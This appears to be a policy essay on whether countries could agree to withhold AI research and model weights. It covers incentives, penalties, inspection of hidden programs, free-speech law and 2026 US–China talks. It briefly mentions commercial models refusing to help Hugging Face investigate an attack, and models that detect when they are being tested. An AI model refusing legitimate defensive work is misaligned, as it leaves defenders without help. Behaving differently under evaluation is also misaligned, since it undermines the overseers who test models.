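Suppose that five countries have roughly equal AI industries. A country that releases its best model gains 3 points from new users, prestige and recruits. The release also helps hidden programs, which costs each of the five countries 1 point, including the one that released it. One country's result then depends on what the others do:

| Other countries that release | Result if it withholds | Result if it releases |
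|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |

Each country is 2 points better off if it releases its model, whatever the others do. All five therefore release and get −2 each, although they would have got 0 if all had withheld. A country could sincerely want everyone to stop publishing and still have good reason to continue until everyone does.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives a real example of this incentive. He wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it will leave the global open-weight market to China. Most of the capable open models are already Chinese, so an agreement without China would leave out the largest publisher of open weights.

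An outside publisher can do more damage than the points suggest. The next table applies the calculation behind the 3.9 and 20 years, assuming that the parties publish nothing while outsiders continue to supply part of the progress:

| Share of public progress from outsiders | Years the hidden program needs | Delay gained by the parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 16 years |
| 10% | 14 | 10 years |
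| 25% | 10 | 6 years |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 3.9 | None |

An outsider that supplies half of the progress removes about five-sixths of the delay that the parties gain by withholding research. The first tenth of outside progress shortens the delay by six years, while an increase from half to all of it shortens the delay by less than three. A little help makes a large difference to a program that otherwise has only its own slow work.

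The parties would still give up their users and prestige for the remaining 2.6 years, and some would probably decide that this was not worth it. The figures may overstate the problem, because outsiders also learn from the parties' research and would slow down without it. But outsiders might also speed up if researchers who wanted to publish left to join them.

### Inducements and penalties

In the five-country example, a penalty of more than 2 points would make withholding the better choice. Inspectors have an easier task here than with chips, since anyone can see a public release. But a country could release a model anonymously, and if the others could identify the source only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points.

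The threat that everyone will start publishing again might be enough by itself to keep countries in the agreement. Suppose the countries face the same choice every year, and one of them breaks the agreement. It gains 2 points in the first year, but if the others then release their own models, it loses 2 points every year after that and is worse off by the third year. The threat would be weaker if the country expected the agreement to collapse soon anyway, or if a single release, such as the weights of an AI that could do research, gave it most of the benefit at once.

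The MIRI draft would attract members with security guarantees and access to AI computing for permitted uses. It proposes economic sanctions, visa bans and limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment for countries that refuse to cooperate. Access to chips is probably the strongest incentive for an outside publisher, which needs chips to train the models it wants to release.

The parties could also pay an outsider not to publish. Suppose the outsider would gain the same 3 points by releasing its model, and each of the five countries would lose 1 point. If each country paid it 0.7 points to withhold the model, the outsider would receive 3.5 points and every country would be better off. But other developers might then announce plans to publish in order to get paid too.

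No such payment or penalty would stop a member from secretly passing withheld research to its own program. The parties would need informants to detect this. Scher takes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower scheme as a model. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that offers of asylum might have to include a whistleblower's family.

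### What inspectors would no longer see

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, systematically collects and analyses published science. Scher thinks AI inspectors could easily do the same. They might find a paper on a forbidden training method, or a conference where people discussed one, although he expects this to work mainly against people who are not hiding. Specialists who suddenly stop publishing, as Western physicists did during the Second World War, would be a clue to a covert program.

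Suppose that 5,000 AI researchers in a country normally publish every year, and that a hidden program recruits 100 of them, who stop publishing. About 10 per cent of the others also stop in any given year because they have changed jobs, fallen ill or run out of ideas. Inspectors would find 590 silent researchers, of whom 100, or about one in six, worked for the program. The list would not prove anything, but it would be short enough for inspectors to search for people who had also moved to the same town.

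If everyone stopped publishing, all 5,000 researchers would be silent and only one in fifty would be a recruit. Inspectors who looked for silent researchers would then do no better than if they chose names at random.

The clue is weaker in AI than in this example. Large companies already publish little, so a researcher who leaves a university for a company may stop publishing for ordinary reasons. A careful government could also have its recruits keep publishing minor papers under their own names. Losing the clue would matter most if the hidden program depended on academics.

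Withholding research would also make it harder to know how far methods had advanced. Inspectors need to know roughly how many chips a dangerous training run requires to decide which clusters to look for. If that number fell from 11,000 to 1,200 while nobody was publishing, they might keep looking for the larger clusters. Scher proposes testing declared AI models for unexplained improvements, which could reveal that somebody had found better methods. But inspectors would need access to the models, and he notes that some models can now detect when they are being tested.

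Secrecy would also make it harder for inspectors to review declared training runs. Most legal research is now public, so an unfamiliar method in a company's code would be suspicious. If legal research were also secret, the company could say it had developed the method with permission and never published it.

One reply is that researchers could file their work confidentially with the inspectors. The inspectors could then see who had stopped filing, follow the progress of methods and check a company's claim that it invented something legally. Scher suggests two arrangements that could support such a system. High-risk organisations could keep records and hand over selected ones on request, or enter their code in a signed ledger for inspectors to audit later.

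Laboratories could record papers in the ledger without revealing their methods straight away. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a *hash*, from any file, and changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. A laboratory could file the hash of each paper and keep the paper itself locked up. If inspectors later asked for the paper, they could check that nobody had altered it since the filing date. They might open a random 5 per cent of the papers, enough to follow general progress without collecting every new idea in one place.

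Confidential filing would restore part of what is lost when research goes unpublished. Inspectors could count how many papers each researcher filed, but a government could have an AI write plausible papers for its missing specialists. A few busy inspectors might be less likely than colleagues in the same field to notice that the papers lacked substance. The inspectors would also come from member governments, so any paper they read could reach a hidden program. Confidential filing also wouldn't let outside experts examine the evidence, and their freedom to do so is the main point of Cotra's case for transparency.

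### Costs to researchers and defenders

Somebody would lose time over each of the 199 harmless papers in the screening example. A doctoral student might wait months to publish the work she was counting on to get a job, while a rival in a country outside the agreement published first. AI safety research would often need the same review, because it tends to produce better training methods as a side effect. Safety researchers would also have fewer strong models whose internals they could study, unless they worked for a developer or had access to the shared library.

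Defenders would lose models they could run themselves, like the one Hugging Face used to examine an attack on the company after commercial models refused. The parties could keep vetted models for emergencies, but they would have to decide in advance which hospitals, banks and foreign companies could use them.

Countries without leading AI developers would lose more. Shivam pointed out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (October 2026) that China's draft export controls created uncertainty for Indian businesses that rely on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Running these models on their own machines gives the businesses more control over their data and costs. If the United States and China both withheld weights, India would have a strong reason to stay outside the agreement and support its own publisher.

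Scher warns that governments could also abuse the tools for checking research to suppress legitimate work, watch political opponents or steal secrets. Even well-meaning officials could write bad rules that damage unrelated research. Limiting the release of weights carries less of this risk than reviewing papers, because only a few dozen organisations release strong models, while a review would give officials a say over what thousands of scientists may write.

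### American free-speech law

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to *prior restraints*, government orders that block publication in advance. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would lead to classic cases of prior restraint. To defend one in court, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

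That standard comes from a 1971 case in which the government tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War, and lost. So to block publication of a paper on AI, an agency would have to persuade a judge that the danger was real and close, even if it had already classified the paper.

The government did better in 1979, when The Progressive, a magazine, planned an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act treats some nuclear information as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment somebody produces it. A district court blocked the article. A newspaper then published a letter on the subject, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

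The 1979 case is weak support for classifying AI research. The judge had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. AI agents have since broken into several organisations' computers, but those break-ins did far less damage than a hydrogen bomb would.

The government would have a better chance of limiting weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They think courts would accept a licensing system for model releases if it had four safeguards:

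- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- quick decisions;
- a right of appeal to the courts;
- a duty on the government to justify each refusal.

A court might still decide that the system restricted speech because of its content, which would make the system much harder to defend. Mark and Scher suggest that the government could then rely on a 2010 case about a group that wanted to teach law and peaceful conflict resolution to organisations on the American terrorist list. The Supreme Court let the government forbid this without proving that the organisations were about to attack. A ban on releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons might be upheld for similar reasons, although Mark and Scher think some courts would find the danger of losing control of an AI too abstract.

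Using AI to do the research would not avoid the problem. Mark and Scher think that text a person produces with a language model probably counts as that person's speech, so a scientist who publishes an AI's discovery would have much the same protection as one who publishes her own. Scher does expect fewer legal objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people.

Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could run either system, and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. A public trial of a leaker can reveal more of the secret, so officials often use internal discipline instead.

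The First Amendment restricts only the government, so companies can still choose to keep their own work private. An American government could therefore probably carry out an agreement on weights, and a voluntary one on companies' methods, more easily than one that stopped universities from publishing. The Chinese government can restrict a technology by adding it to a ministry's list, and it might worry about binding its own researchers in return for an American promise that a single American judge could block.

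### What governments have proposed since September 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI risks, but published accounts of the talks do not mention withholding research. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments would hold their first meeting by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models, human control and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

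At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this came from Bessent and did not appear in any written statement. On 20 November, Trump said he and Xi had also agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about them or when anyone would negotiate them.

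The guardrails could in principle include limits on releasing weights. But Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so a joint system for reviewing research looks unlikely for now. His administration's idea of making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models would discourage customers but wouldn't stop anyone from publishing. Reuters reported that it was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration.

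China's draft export rules are the closest thing to an official proposal for withholding AI technology, but they are unilateral. Chinese analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, say the rules are meant to protect national security and keep core technology from leaving the country. Besides weights, the draft covers private source code, training methods and ways to keep clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips working together. A hidden program abroad would especially need the cluster methods.

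One part of the plan has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide, explains that exporting includes licensing a model's weights to a foreign user, but that registering is different from asking for permission. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

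China's expanded export controls were still only a proposal on 3 December, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). They would also work differently from publication restraint, because the draft exempts public technology and makes open-source releases easier to license. A Chinese company would therefore find it harder to sell a method privately to one foreign customer than to give it to everyone.
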